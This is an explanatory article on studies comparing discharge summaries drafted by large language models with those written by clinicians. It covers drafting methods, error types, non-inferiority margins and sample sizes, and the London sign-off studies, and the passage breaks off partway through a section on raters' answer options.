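# Are discharge summaries written by large language models as good as those written by clinicians? The studies and what they measure

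## What a discharge summary contains and how a model drafts one

When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. It records what happened during the stay and what needs to happen next, and the patient often gets a copy. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes new text in response to instructions and source documents, can draft the summary from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on the patient. Many of their papers describe the model's summaries as "comparable" to clinicians' own. Judging that claim requires knowing what information the model was given, which part of the summary it wrote, and whether a clinician corrected the text before anyone scored it.

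### The document, its writers and its readers

A good discharge summary covers at least the diagnoses, the hospital course (a short narrative of the stay), medication changes, pending test results, and the follow-up plan. Someone else has to act on the last two. If a biopsy result comes back a week after the patient goes home, the general practitioner (GP) will probably chase it only if the summary lists it as pending.

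Official requirements vary a lot. The UK discharge standard, *Transfer of Care* from the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), has 22 sections. Six are mandatory: the patient's details, the GP practice, the diagnoses, a clinical summary, allergies, and the person who filled in the record. Ten more, including the plan and requested actions, should go in whenever the information exists. The other six, including medications and investigation results, are optional.

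The US federal rule requires much less. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a hospital's records must include a discharge summary that gives the result of the stay, the follow-up arrangements and the "disposition of case", roughly where the patient goes next. Professional bodies ask for more, and the American College of Cardiology (2014) collected their recommendations. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, listed six components, including the reason for hospitalization and the attending physician's signature. The National Quality Forum added a list of tests with results still pending at discharge and a reconciled medication list, one checked against what the patient took before.

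The EHR can fill in much of a discharge summary without a language model. PRSB expects hospital systems to pull diagnoses, procedures, medications and results from the record, and leaves the clinical summary and the plan to the person completing the form. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* that clinicians have to write the hospital course and the discharge instructions, the section addressed to the patient, from scratch because they cannot readily copy either from earlier notes.

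This is why model drafting has concentrated on the narrative, and why a paper about "discharge summaries" may have tested only part of the document. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool that writes the hospital course section at a Dutch academic hospital. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) had models write a one-line summary, a brief narrative and a problem-by-problem account. The study excluded standard patient instructions and any medical recommendation that was not already in the notes.

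Doctors early in their training often write the discharge summary. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes NYU Langone, a New York hospital system where residents (doctors in specialist training) write hospital courses under a senior physician's supervision. Clinicians there update a hospital course note throughout the stay. The note feeds automatically into the discharge summary and is supposed to be edited before the patient leaves.

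Writing a discharge summary is awkward for anyone because one person has to account for the work of a whole team. About 80% of EHR data is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of a five-hospital group in London. That text is scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and reports. April Liang, a hospital physician quoted in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, estimates that a single summary takes 15 to 30 minutes. NHS England's *2026/27 NHS Standard Contract* (2026) requires hospitals to send the summary to the GP within 24 hours of discharge. The US rule allows 30 days for completing the medical record, though a patient who moves to a nursing home needs a correct medication list the same evening.

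GPs, care homes and community services all read the discharge summary, and PRSB considers it best practice to share it with the patient. Carenzo and colleagues call GPs and patients the key readers, but acknowledge that only hospital residents rated the drafts in their study.

### From the record to a draft

Carenzo and colleagues give the fullest account of the drafting steps. Their system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, collected every clinical document from the patient's admission. The team removed some nursing notes and board-round entries, which they judged uninformative, and any existing discharge summary, which the model could have copied. (Mehri and colleagues likewise withheld any hospital course note already in the record.) Software then stripped formatting codes and stock phrases from the remaining notes and joined them into one text in the order they were written.

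The order of events matters in a hospital course, which is largely an account of what led to what. Carenzo and colleagues had to use anonymised notes that had lost the time stamps a live system would keep, and this made it harder for the model to put events in sequence.

The text then has to fit the model's context window, the most it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In London, the notes from some stays exceeded the 128,000-token limit. The team split the notes from each of these stays into five overlapping pieces, had the model delete repeated information from each piece, and rejoined them.

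The tool that Small and colleagues tested used older models with smaller context windows, so it summarised the notes in stages. One model summarised each eligible note longer than 500 characters. Another merged those into daily summaries, and then into "daily deltas", short accounts of what had changed from one day to the next. The final draft came from summaries of summaries, which Small and colleagues blame for frequent mistakes in chronology. Models with longer context windows no longer need this workaround.

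The notes then go to the model with a prompt, a written instruction that sets the summary's sections, style and intended reader. Carenzo and colleagues based their prompt on UK guidance on discharge summaries, asked for medical acronyms to be written in full, and included four worked examples. In the Dutch hospital, the prompt belongs to Epic, the company that supplies the EHR, and Epic does not disclose the exact wording. Mehri and colleagues give only an outline of it, which includes instructions to leave out routine detail and to avoid inferences that the notes do not support. The instruction to leave out routine detail could also lead the model to leave out too much.

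The model then generates the text. Mehri and colleagues generated one draft per patient at a temperature of 0, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

Some newer systems add a checking stage. MedAgentBrief, a workflow that Grolleau and colleagues built at Stanford, first drafts a summary from only the admission history and the last progress note. It then works through the remaining notes in date order, adding whatever seems important and tagging each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it checks for unsupported claims and turns the tags into citations. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system that scores how well the record supports each passage of a draft, then rewrites only the weakly supported ones. Checks like these are suited to finding false statements, but to find missing facts a system has to go back to the notes, as MedAgentBrief does in its middle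 stage.

Tools also differ in how they deliver drafts. In a 2025 pilot at Stanford, doctors received the drafts each morning by secure email and could ignore them. In the live version of the Dutch tool, the draft appears inside the EHR as editable text, and clinicians must review and edit it.

### What never reaches the model

The Dutch tool takes in selected types of note, the problem list, some coded events and basic demographic data. Vital signs, laboratory results, imaging findings and operative details are not entered separately, so the model has them only if a clinician mentioned them in a note. If a potassium result arrives on the last day after the final ward-round entry, a doctor writing the summary by hand can look it up in the EHR, but the model has no access to it.

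The record itself also has gaps. Carenzo and colleagues point out that doctors rarely document that they have completed a task. The model therefore has to infer which tasks are still outstanding, and it is often wrong. Specialist advice given over the phone frequently goes unrecorded. A clinician who looked after the patient can fill these gaps from memory or by asking a colleague, so some clinician-written summaries will contain true and useful information that no model working from the notes could have included.

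### The three texts that studies compare

In this field's studies, the word "summary" can refer to three kinds of text. A clinician-written summary is one a clinician wrote without a model, either in routine care or specially for a study. An unedited draft is the model's text as generated. An edited draft is the model's text after a clinician has reviewed and corrected it.

Mehri and colleagues tested unedited drafts because editing would have mixed the quality of the model with the habits of the editor. That is a reasonable choice, but it means their result concerns text that the hospital's live system is not supposed to send out. In the study by Small and colleagues, residents edited both the model's draft and the hospital course that clinicians had originally written for the same patient, and senior physicians then compared the two edited versions. The clinician-written text in that comparison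 was therefore an improved version of what the next doctor actually received. A Korean emergency-department study, summarised by the urgent-care journal JUCM, covered manual notes, LLM drafts and LLM-assisted notes for the same 50 cases.

Results for unedited drafts do not carry over to edited ones, or the reverse, because editing can make a draft better or worse. A clinician who knows the patient may correct a wrong dose, while a tired one may skim a fluent paragraph and approve it, or cut a sentence that mattered. A high score for edited drafts therefore partly reflects the editors' work and does not justify sending drafts out unread. Clinician-written summaries also vary in quality, and one rushed at the end of a shift is easier to match than one written with care for a study.

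Some studies ask raters questions that do not clearly separate a draft from an edited draft. Carenzo and colleagues asked doctors whether they would sign the model's summary, and offered the answers "yes", "no" and "yes, with minor changes". A doctor who chooses the last answer is approving an edited version that has not been written yet.

Whichever texts a study compares, reviewers should usually score them without knowing which came from the model, often in random order, so that their opinion of AI does not affect the scores. This blinding may be imperfect because reviewers can sometimes recognise a model's style, as Mehri and colleagues and Small and colleagues both acknowledge.

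### Omission, inaccuracy and hallucination

Reviewers who look for errors mostly sort them into three types. An omission is relevant information in the record that the summary leaves out. An inaccuracy is information from the record that the summary states wrongly. A hallucination is information in the summary that has no basis in the record.

Mrs Hale, an invented patient aged 76, comes into hospital with pneumonia, and blood tests show acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Her doctors stop ramipril, a blood pressure tablet that can make the problem worse. She recovers on antibiotics and fluids and goes home after five days. In the last note, her doctors ask the GP to repeat the kidney blood test in one week and then decide whether she should restart ramipril.

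| Version | Hospital course and plan |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Pneumonia with acute kidney injury. She had antibiotics and fluids. We stopped ramipril. GP: please repeat the kidney blood test in one week, then decide about ramipril. |
| With an omission | Pneumonia with acute kidney injury. She had antibiotics and fluids. GP: please repeat the kidney blood test in one week. |
| With an inaccuracy | Pneumonia with acute kidney injury. She had antibiotics and fluids. We stopped ramipril. GP: please repeat the kidney blood test in one month, then decide about ramipril. |
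| With a hallucination | Pneumonia with acute kidney injury. She had antibiotics and fluids. A CT scan showed no clot in the lungs. We stopped ramipril. GP: please repeat the kidney blood test in one week, then decide about ramipril. |

The omission leaves the GP with no reason to stop renewing the ramipril prescription. The inaccuracy delays the blood test by three weeks. Because of the hallucination, a doctor who sees Mrs Hale short of breath next month may discount a clot on the basis of a scan that never took place. Reviewers judge separately, using harm scales, how much harm each error could do. The omission is probably the hardest for a reader to catch, since nothing in that version is false and it looks complete. The wrong date and the imaginary scan appear in the text, so a reader can check them against the record.

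A statement with no basis in the record can still be true. Suppose the doctor who treated Mrs Hale adds to the summary that her daughter had phoned to report dizzy spells at home, but nobody had recorded the call in the notes. A reviewer who has only the notes would have to count that true sentence as a hallucination.

Studies also label errors differently. Grolleau and colleagues group fabrications and contradictions of the record as "errors of commission". Small and colleagues ask whether a text is "confabulation-free", and they define confabulation to include any erroneous entry, so Mrs Hale's wrong date would count. Some errors fit two labels. In one case, a patient had switched from fondaparinux to apixaban, both anti-clotting drugs, but the draft presented this as simply starting apixaban. Grolleau and colleagues count this as a contradiction of the record, but another reviewer could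 reasonably call it an omission of the earlier drug. Two studies can therefore report different error rates for the same faults.

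## What non-inferiority means and how a margin is set for a document

A model's draft can be worth using even if it is slightly worse than a clinician's summary. A hospital might accept the loss of quality to save its doctors writing time, as long as it knows how large the loss is. Researchers run non-inferiority studies for this situation. Before collecting any data, they set a margin, which is the largest loss of quality they would accept. They then test whether the true loss is smaller than the margin.

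The non-inferiority design comes from drug trials, where researchers often cannot ethically give patients a placebo and so compare a new drug with one already in use. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) is the US guidance on such trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is still a draft, and public consultation on it closed in May 2026. Neither covers documents, but most of the mistakes they describe are just as easy to make when comparing discharge summaries.

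### The hypotheses

Let d be the quality of the LLM summaries minus the quality of the clinician-written ones, in whatever unit the study uses. A negative d means that the model's summaries are worse. Let M be the margin, written as a positive number. The study then tests two hypotheses against each other:

- Null hypothesis: d ≤ −M. The LLM summaries are worse by M or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: d > −M. The LLM summaries are better, the same, or worse by less than M.

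Researchers estimate d from a sample and calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values of d that fit the data. They have shown non-inferiority if the lower end of that interval lies above −M. If M is 5 percentage points, an interval from −3 to +4 passes and an interval from −6 to +9 fails, even though the middle of the second interval is more favourable to the model. Under this rule, a model that is worse by exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing.

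Other questions about the same two sets of summaries need other tests.

| Question | Null hypothesis | What the 95% interval for d must do |
|---|---|---|
| Are the LLM summaries better? (superiority) | d ≤ 0 | Lie wholly above 0 |
| Are they not unacceptably worse? (non-inferiority) | d ≤ −M | Lie wholly above −M |
| Are they close in both directions? (equivalence) | d ≤ −M or d ≥ M | Lie wholly between −M and +M |
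| Is there any difference? (difference test) | d = 0 | Exclude 0 |

The null hypothesis is the position that stands until the data rule it out. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the model's summaries are unacceptably worse than clinicians', so a study with too little data does not establish that the model is acceptable. In a difference test, the null hypothesis is that the two kinds of summary are equally good, so a study with too little data leaves in place an assumption that favors the model.

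Many papers on discharge summaries use the word "comparable", which is not in the table. It sounds most like equivalence, a stronger claim than non-inferiority. The FDA warns that even a successful non-inferiority trial will only rarely justify calling a drug "equivalent" or "similar" to the older one.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "as good as"

A difference test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if d were 0. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value above 0.05 means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one.

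In three hypothetical studies, reviewers judge 90% of clinician-written summaries and 88% of unedited drafts acceptable. Each study has a margin of 5 percentage points and different patients in each arm. The studies differ only in the number of summaries. The interval for d is −2 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error is the square root of [(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ n], where n is the number of summaries per arm.

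| Summaries per arm | Observed d (points) | 95% interval | p-value of the difference test | Non-inferior at 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 | −10.7 to +6.7 | 0.65 | No |
| 1,000 | −2 | −4.7 to +0.7 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 10,000 | −2 | −2.9 to −1.1 | Below 0.001 | Yes |

The smallest study has the highest p-value and the weakest evidence. It could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the model might be 10 points worse. Researchers who want that result can get it by recruiting few enough patients.

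In the largest study, the drafts were significantly worse than the clinicians' summaries and also non-inferior to them. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, point out that these results don't contradict each other, because the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior". The drafts were worse by an amount the researchers had agreed to tolerate.

In medicine too, a new treatment can count as non-inferior although it is statistically significantly worse than the old one. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, found three such cases when they sorted 182 non-inferiority comparisons from five leading medical journals by the rules of CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. One was a targeted form of radiotherapy for breast cancer. Its local recurrence rate was 0.7 percentage points higher than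 that of whole-breast radiotherapy, and the margin was 2.5 points. Anyone who reads only the verdict "non-inferior" will miss that the new treatment was significantly worse. Another 15 comparisons counted as inconclusive although the new treatment was significantly worse. Aberegg and colleagues conclude that the rules favour new treatments.

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) illustrates the small-study problem, though for summaries of medical literature. Evaluators rated the specialists' summaries 8.14 on average for usefulness and those by Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 7.34 (p = 0.057). For completeness, the averages were 8.86 and 8.40 (p = 0.130). The paper reports "no significant difference" on either measure. However, working back from the p-values gives rough 95% intervals for d, the model's average minus the specialists',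 of −1.6 to 0 for usefulness and −1.1 to +0.1 for completeness. The data are therefore compatible with a loss of a point or more on each measure. Evaluators also preferred the specialists' version more often than any model's.

### How many summaries a study needs

For a yes-or-no outcome such as "acceptable", researchers can calculate in advance how many summaries they need. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* give the usual formula. If C is the true proportion of acceptable clinician-written summaries and L the true proportion of acceptable LLM summaries, the number needed in each arm is:

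n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [C(1 − C) + L(1 − L)] ÷ (L − C + M)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the one-sided 2.5% test and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance that the study will show non-inferiority if C and L are what the researchers assumed. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

If 90% of summaries in each arm are acceptable, the square bracket is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the top of the fraction is 7.85 × 0.18 = 1.413. With a 10-point margin, n is 1.413 ÷ 0.01, or about 142 summaries per arm. With a 5-point margin, n is 1.413 ÷ 0.0025, or about 565, because halving the margin quadruples the sample size needed. A study with 50 summaries per arm and a 5-point margin would have only about a 13% chance of showing non-inferiority, even if the model were exactly as good as the clinicians.

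These figures assume that the model really is as good. Julious and Campbell (2012), in *Tutorial in Biostatistics*, calculate that at 90% power, with 90% acceptable in the control arm and a 5-point margin, a study needs 757 per arm if the two arms are equal, 1,234 if the new arm is truly 1 point worse and 2,284 if it is 2 points worse. They caution that the formula may become unreliable when the expected proportion is above 90% and recommend simulating the study instead.

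The formula is for separate groups of patients. Many documentation studies instead compare two summaries of the same stay, which usually takes fewer patients because a difficult case is difficult for both writers. The number needed then depends on how often the two summaries get different verdicts. If 10% of pairs have one acceptable and one unacceptable summary, and each writer produces the unacceptable one in half of those pairs, a 5-point margin needs about 314 patients. Adding reviewers does not have the same effect as adding patients, because three doctors scoring the same 100 summaries still cover only 100 hospital stays.

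### Setting a margin for a document

For a claim that a new treatment is nearly as good as an old one, the European Medicines Agency expects researchers to justify the margin clinically, using knowledge of the disease and patients' experience. It rejects an arbitrary margin chosen so that a study of feasible size can meet it. For discharge summaries, a clinical justification has to start with what the GP or patient reading them would lose if they got worse by the margin, M. That loss depends heavily on the unit in which M is measured.

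A margin is easiest to explain in percentage points of acceptable summaries. If a hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, a 5-point margin allows up to 1,000 more unacceptable summaries a year. The hospital could defend that figure if it knew what usually happens after a bad summary, for example whether the GP phones the ward or nobody notices. Researchers also need to define "acceptable" in advance, because how they count an answer such as "yes, with minor changes", which Carenzo and colleagues offered, could easily change the result by more than the margin. A yes-or-no verdict is also worse at detecting a difference than a continuous score, so the European Medicines Agency advises against converting a continuous outcome into a binary one for a non-inferiority claim.

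A margin set in points on a rating scale keeps more of the detail and needs fewer summaries. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point (a measure of how widely they spread), a half-point margin needs only about 63 summaries per arm. But the meaning of half a point is much harder to explain. The average could fall by that much because many summaries became slightly clumsier or, far more dangerously, because one in eight dropped from 5 to 1 and the rest stayed the same. To justify a half-point margin, researchers could ask GPs to read summaries with known scores and see how low a score has to be before they miss things or make different decisions.

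*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes PDSQI-9, a tool for rating LLM summaries that was tested on real hospital records. Its developers adapted an older instrument for clinicians' notes because LLM text also needs checking for problems such as hallucinations and omissions. Validation can show that a score measures quality consistently, but not how large a drop in score a hospital can accept.

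Errors per summary are a more concrete measure. A margin of 0.2 means accepting up to one extra error in every five summaries. But in a plain count, a misspelt ward name counts the same as a missing blood thinner. The total can also stay level while the mix gets worse, for example if a model makes fewer inaccuracies but more omissions, which readers are less likely to catch. A separate margin for omissions, stricter than the one for visible errors, would address this.

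Error counts also depend on reviewers agreeing about what an error is. In *VeriFact* (2025), three clinicians checked each of 13,290 statements against patients' records. Among single-fact statements, they agreed on 88.5% of those from LLM-written text and 73.3% of those from human-written text. Most disagreements involved a statement that at least one clinician thought the record did not support. Error counts are therefore probably less reliable for clinicians' summaries than for the model's. If reviewers wrongly mark true statements as errors more often in the clinicians' summaries, the model will look better than it is.

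For harmful errors, which matter most to patients, the European Medicines Agency's draft is more useful than the American guidance, which leaves out safety comparisons. The draft treats "non-inferior safety" as a separate aim, with a margin based on how much added risk would be acceptable.

Harmful errors are also rare, so a margin that looks strict for acceptability can be very lax for harm. Suppose 2% of clinician-written summaries contain a harmful error. A 5-point margin would let the model's rate rise to almost 7%, more than three times as high, and by the formula above the study would need only about 123 summaries per arm. A 1-point margin would still allow 50% more harmful errors, and the study would need roughly 3,100 summaries per arm. The formula is only a rough guide at rates this low. A relative margin, such as "no more than 1.5 times the clinicians' rate", avoids some of this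 problem. The FDA notes that trials of heart drugs usually express the margin as a share of the old drug's benefit.

*Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should equal the smallest clinically important difference, which researchers can find by asking clinicians and patients for the smallest difference they would care about. The European Medicines Agency wants a smaller margin, one that marks a clinically irrelevant difference. The stricter view seems right for discharge summaries because omissions are hard to notice. Schumi and Wittes also suggest asking clinicians or patients how much they would give up, though they doubt that regulators would accept the answer without data on the expected effects. For a summary, the people to ask are GPs and patients rather than hospital residents, who gain the time saved on writing and don't have to work from the summaries afterwards.

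Time saved might justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one when a new drug has another important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency does not let researchers widen a margin for advantages they merely assume when planning the trial, and prefers a separate test for the advantage. The European approach is safer for documents because patients bear the risk of a worse summary while doctors get the time, and researchers should measure the time saving before relying on it. A hospital could test non-inferiority on quality and superiority on minutes spent, and weigh the two results openly.

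### Why a summed score can hide a loss

Researchers often rate a summary on several qualities and add up the scores. A total makes for one tidy comparison, but it treats a point of brevity as worth exactly as much as a point of completeness. Suppose reviewers give these average scores on three five-point scales:

| Quality | Clinician-written | Unedited draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.5 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
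| Correctness | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 3.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Total | 12.5 | 12.7 | +0.2 |

The draft has the higher total score, so in a large enough study it would pass any reasonable non-inferiority margin on the total, and perhaps a superiority test as well. But it scores most of a point lower on completeness, and the missing information may include the follow-up test that the GP was supposed to order.

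Language models are likely to show this pattern, because the easiest way to shorten a summary is to leave things out. Conciseness matters, since a busy GP may not finish a long summary. But a gain in conciseness shouldn't offset a loss of completeness, because a reader can skim past extra text but can't recover missing information.

The remedy is to set a margin for each quality and require the summaries to meet all of them. Because every test has to succeed, this does not raise the risk of a false pass, but it does make success harder. With 80% power on each of three unrelated ratings, the chance of passing all three is only about 51%, so the study has to be bigger. Researchers who cannot run a bigger study could test completeness and correctness for non-inferiority and report conciseness separately.

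### What drug trials require and documentation studies often lack

Regulators need more than a small difference between a new drug and an older one to conclude that the new drug works. They also ask how the margin was chosen, how well the older drug works, and whether the trial could have detected a worse drug.

An FDA example shows the reasoning behind a good drug margin. Reteplase was a new clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, and its makers compared it with an older one, streptokinase. Pooled placebo-controlled trials had found that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the cautious end of that estimate was 2.1 points. The FDA calls this cautious figure M1, the whole effect the old drug can be relied on to have. Clinicians then decided that a new drug should lose no more than half of that benefit, which gave a working margin, M2, of 1.05 points. Reteplase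 met this margin and reached the market.

Documentation studies seldom have anything like M1. Calculating it requires knowing how much better patients do with a clinician-written summary than with none, and hospitals can hardly withhold summaries to find out. Without an M1, a 10-point margin has no measured effect to support it. Antibiotic trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 points because, the FDA explains, antibiotics tend to have very large effects compared with no treatment. That reason does not justify using the same margin in a study of discharge summaries.

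Even drug trials often fail to justify their margins. Under the CONSORT extension for non-inferiority trials, authors should state the margin and the reason for choosing it. The EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) announced the extension's current form. Yet Aberegg and colleagues found no justification in 58% of the 163 trials they reviewed, and a reproducible one in only 25%. Margins for outcomes measured as proportions averaged 8.7 percentage points and ranged from 0.4 to 25. Still, every trial had a margin in advance, whereas a documentation study that picks its margin after seeing the results can always pick one that the model meets.

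Matching a poor comparator proves little. If the clinicians' summaries in a study omit half of the pending test results, a model that omits half of them will be non-inferior. Quality can also decline over a series of comparisons. Schumi and Wittes describe "biocreep", in which drug B is slightly worse than drug A, drug C is slightly worse than drug B, and each passes its own trial. Suppose a hospital approves a model that is 4 points worse than its clinicians, then a second that is 4 points worse than the first, and then a third that is 4 points worse than the second. With a 5-point margin, each model could pass its own study, but the third would be 12 points worse than the clinicians. Comparing every new model with good clinician-written summaries avoids this.

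Regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. Careless work tends to hide a benefit in a superiority study, making it more likely to fail, but it can help a non-inferiority study succeed by hiding a defect. A trial on hospital wards could hide a defect if doctors were free to ignore the drafts, as they were in the Stanford pilot. Suppose drafts lower the share of acceptable summaries by 8 points when doctors use them, but only half of the doctors do. The share will then be only 4 points lower on wards with the tool, and the drafts may be judged non-inferior with a 5-point margin.

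Inattentive reviewers have a similar effect. Suppose 90% of clinician-written summaries and 80% of drafts are truly acceptable, and the margin is 10 points, so the drafts should fail. If reviewers get one verdict in five wrong at random, they will call about 74% of the clinicians' summaries and 68% of the drafts acceptable, which shrinks the gap to 6 points. With 1,000 summaries per arm, the drafts would pass about half the time instead of 2.5% of the time.

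Julious and Campbell mention the counter-argument that poor studies also have more random scatter, which widens the interval and makes it harder to pass. This does protect small studies to some extent. With 100 summaries per arm, the same drafts would pass only about 9% of the time. A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't restore the shrunken gap, so inattentive reviewers are a bigger problem in a large study than in a small one. Scales on which nearly every summary scores close to the top can also hide a real gap.

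The most direct way to check assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect differences, is to add a third arm. In drug trials the third arm is a placebo, and the established drug should beat it. Giving patients a placebo is often unethical, but reviewers can score a bad discharge summary that is never used in a patient's care. Researchers could take some of the clinicians' summaries, delete the pending tests or change a dose, and mix them in with the rest. If reviewers gave the damaged summaries the same scores as the intact ones, a finding that the model's drafts were non-inferior would be uninformative.

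## The studies designed to test non-inferiority

Only one published comparison of discharge summaries appears to have set a non-inferiority margin before scoring began. That study, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026), took place in a group of London hospitals. An earlier Dutch study also describes its design as non-inferiority but reports ordinary difference tests. The London result is large and hard to explain away statistically. Doubts about it mostly concern its outcome measure, which was whether a doctor would be willing to sign the summary.

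### The London comparison

The Imperial College London researchers used 1,294 real hospital stays. For about half, they kept the clinician's original summary. For the rest, GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, drafted a new summary from the EHR. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries then judged the texts without knowing which came from the model. They decided whether each one was fit for sign-off, meaning a clinician's approval to send it, and rated its accuracy, completeness, clarity, tone and potential for harm.

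*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) gives the detailed figures. The doctors judged 645 drafts and 649 clinician-written summaries from admissions between September 2022 and September 2023. Half the patients were 46 or younger, and half stayed three days or less. Each stay contributed one summary, so the two sets describe different patients, and the comparison is fair only if both groups of stays were about equally hard to summarise.

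| Outcome | LLM drafts | Clinician-written | Difference (points) | Unadjusted 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor would sign, with minor or no edits | 92% | 70% | +22.2 | +18.1 to +26.3 |
| Potential-for-harm score of 3 or more, clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% | −18.9 | −24.0 to −13.8 |
| Potential-for-harm score of 3 or more, plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% | −24.7 | −29.8 to −19.6 |

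The intervals can be calculated from the percentages and the group sizes. For sign-off, the standard error is the square root of [(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 645) + (0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 649)], which is about 2.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of 4.1 points on either side of the observed difference.

Yesil reports that the drafts easily met the margin set in advance, but doesn't give its size. The lower end of the interval for this outcome is about 18 points above zero, so the drafts would have passed with any margin. They also pass the stricter test for superiority. Adding that test requires no statistical adjustment, because an interval wholly above zero has already cleared the margin.

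The study was also big enough to detect a fairly small loss. By the sample-size formula for a yes-or-no outcome, about 645 summaries per arm give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of 5 percentage points if 90% of both kinds of summary are acceptable, or 7 points if 70% are.

The simple interval treats every verdict as independent, but only 12 doctors gave them. If each text had one reader, each doctor read about 108. Strict and lenient doctors would not bias the comparison much as long as each read a similar mix of drafts and clinician-written summaries, since a strict doctor marks down both. Differences between doctors would matter more if some strongly preferred the drafts and others did not. If the gap between the two approval rates varied from doctor to doctor with a standard deviation of 15 points, treating the 12 doctors as the sample would widen the interval to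 roughly 12 to 33 points. The lower end would reach zero only if the standard deviation were about 34 points, and some of the 12 would then have clearly preferred the clinicians' summaries.

Careless rating doesn't explain the result either. Random mistakes would make a gap look smaller, but a doctor who gets one verdict in five wrong at random can approve at most about 80% of any set of summaries, however good they are. These doctors approved 92% of the drafts, so random mistakes can have affected at most about 8% of their verdicts.

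A consistent preference for fluent writing is harder to rule out, because it would widen the gap. After statistical adjustment, the drafts led by 19.4 to 29.1 points on accuracy, completeness, tone and clarity. The leads are similar even though a reader can judge tone from the page alone but has to search the record to judge accuracy. The drafts may have been better on all four qualities, or doctors who liked how a text read may also have rated it higher for accuracy. The four ratings therefore add less evidence to the sign-off result than four separate studies would.

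The harm ratings are consistent with the sign-off result, although *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) found more errors in a model's narratives than in physicians'.

Press coverage went beyond non-inferiority. The German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt headlined its 2026 story *Künstliche Intelligenz erstellt teilweise bessere Entlassungsberichte* ("AI produces partly better discharge reports"). On these ratings, "better" is accurate. Yesil's word "trial" is more misleading, because the patients had all gone home before GPT-4o mini existed, so no draft could have affected their care. GPT-4o mini was already a small, old model when the study came out, which probably counts in the technology's favour.

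### The smaller London study

Imperial's web page lists the main study's journal as *JMIR AI*. That journal published a different, much smaller study by Carenzo and colleagues, which shares ten authors with the main one. Carenzo and colleagues were developing a prompt and did not compare anything with clinicians' summaries.

| | Carenzo and colleagues | Goldsmith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini |
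| Texts scored | 43 and then 39 drafts in development, 9 in the final test | 645 drafts and 649 clinician-written summaries |
| Raters | 4 resident doctors | 12 doctors |
| Margin | None | Set in advance |
| Would sign, with minor or no changes | 8 of 9 drafts | 92% of drafts, 70% of clinician-written summaries |

For the smaller study, the four residents picked 52 stays from patients they had looked after, aiming for variety. The average stay was 15.2 days, far longer than the typical stay in the main study. The team held back nine cases for the final test and used the other 43 to improve the prompt. After the first round, each resident chose the best draft from their own batch as a worked example for the model, which left 39 cases for the second round.

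The approval rate was 89% (eight of nine drafts), close to the 92% in the main study, but nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion. Carenzo and colleagues give a 95% interval of 2% to 43% for the share of drafts a doctor would refuse, and they say the system needs testing in a larger sample.

They also found no significant association between longer stays and worse drafts (p = 0.29). That analysis had 48 cases, so it is weak evidence that long stays are safe to summarise. The question matters because the main study consists largely of short stays.

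The team also ran into practical problems during development that ratings would not show. The content filter on OpenAI's model endpoint refused some notes because it classed their language as violent, so the team had to change the filter's settings. The model also struggled to reconcile the conflicting plans that different specialties, such as the kidney and heart teams, sometimes recorded, whereas a doctor writing the summary could phone both teams to resolve the conflict.

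### What a doctor's willingness to sign measures

The sign-off question that Carenzo and colleagues used, whether a doctor would put their own name to the summary, is sensible. The rater has to weigh every fault together, and the question resembles a decision that doctors make at work. It also avoids adding up scores for brevity and completeness as if they were equally important. But the development rounds show that the result depends a lot on which answers raters can choose from.

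| Answer | First round (43 drafts) | Second round (39 drafts) | Final test (9 drafts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 53% | 54% | 33% |
| Yes, with minor changes | Not offered | 28% | 56% |
| No | 47% | 18% | 11% |

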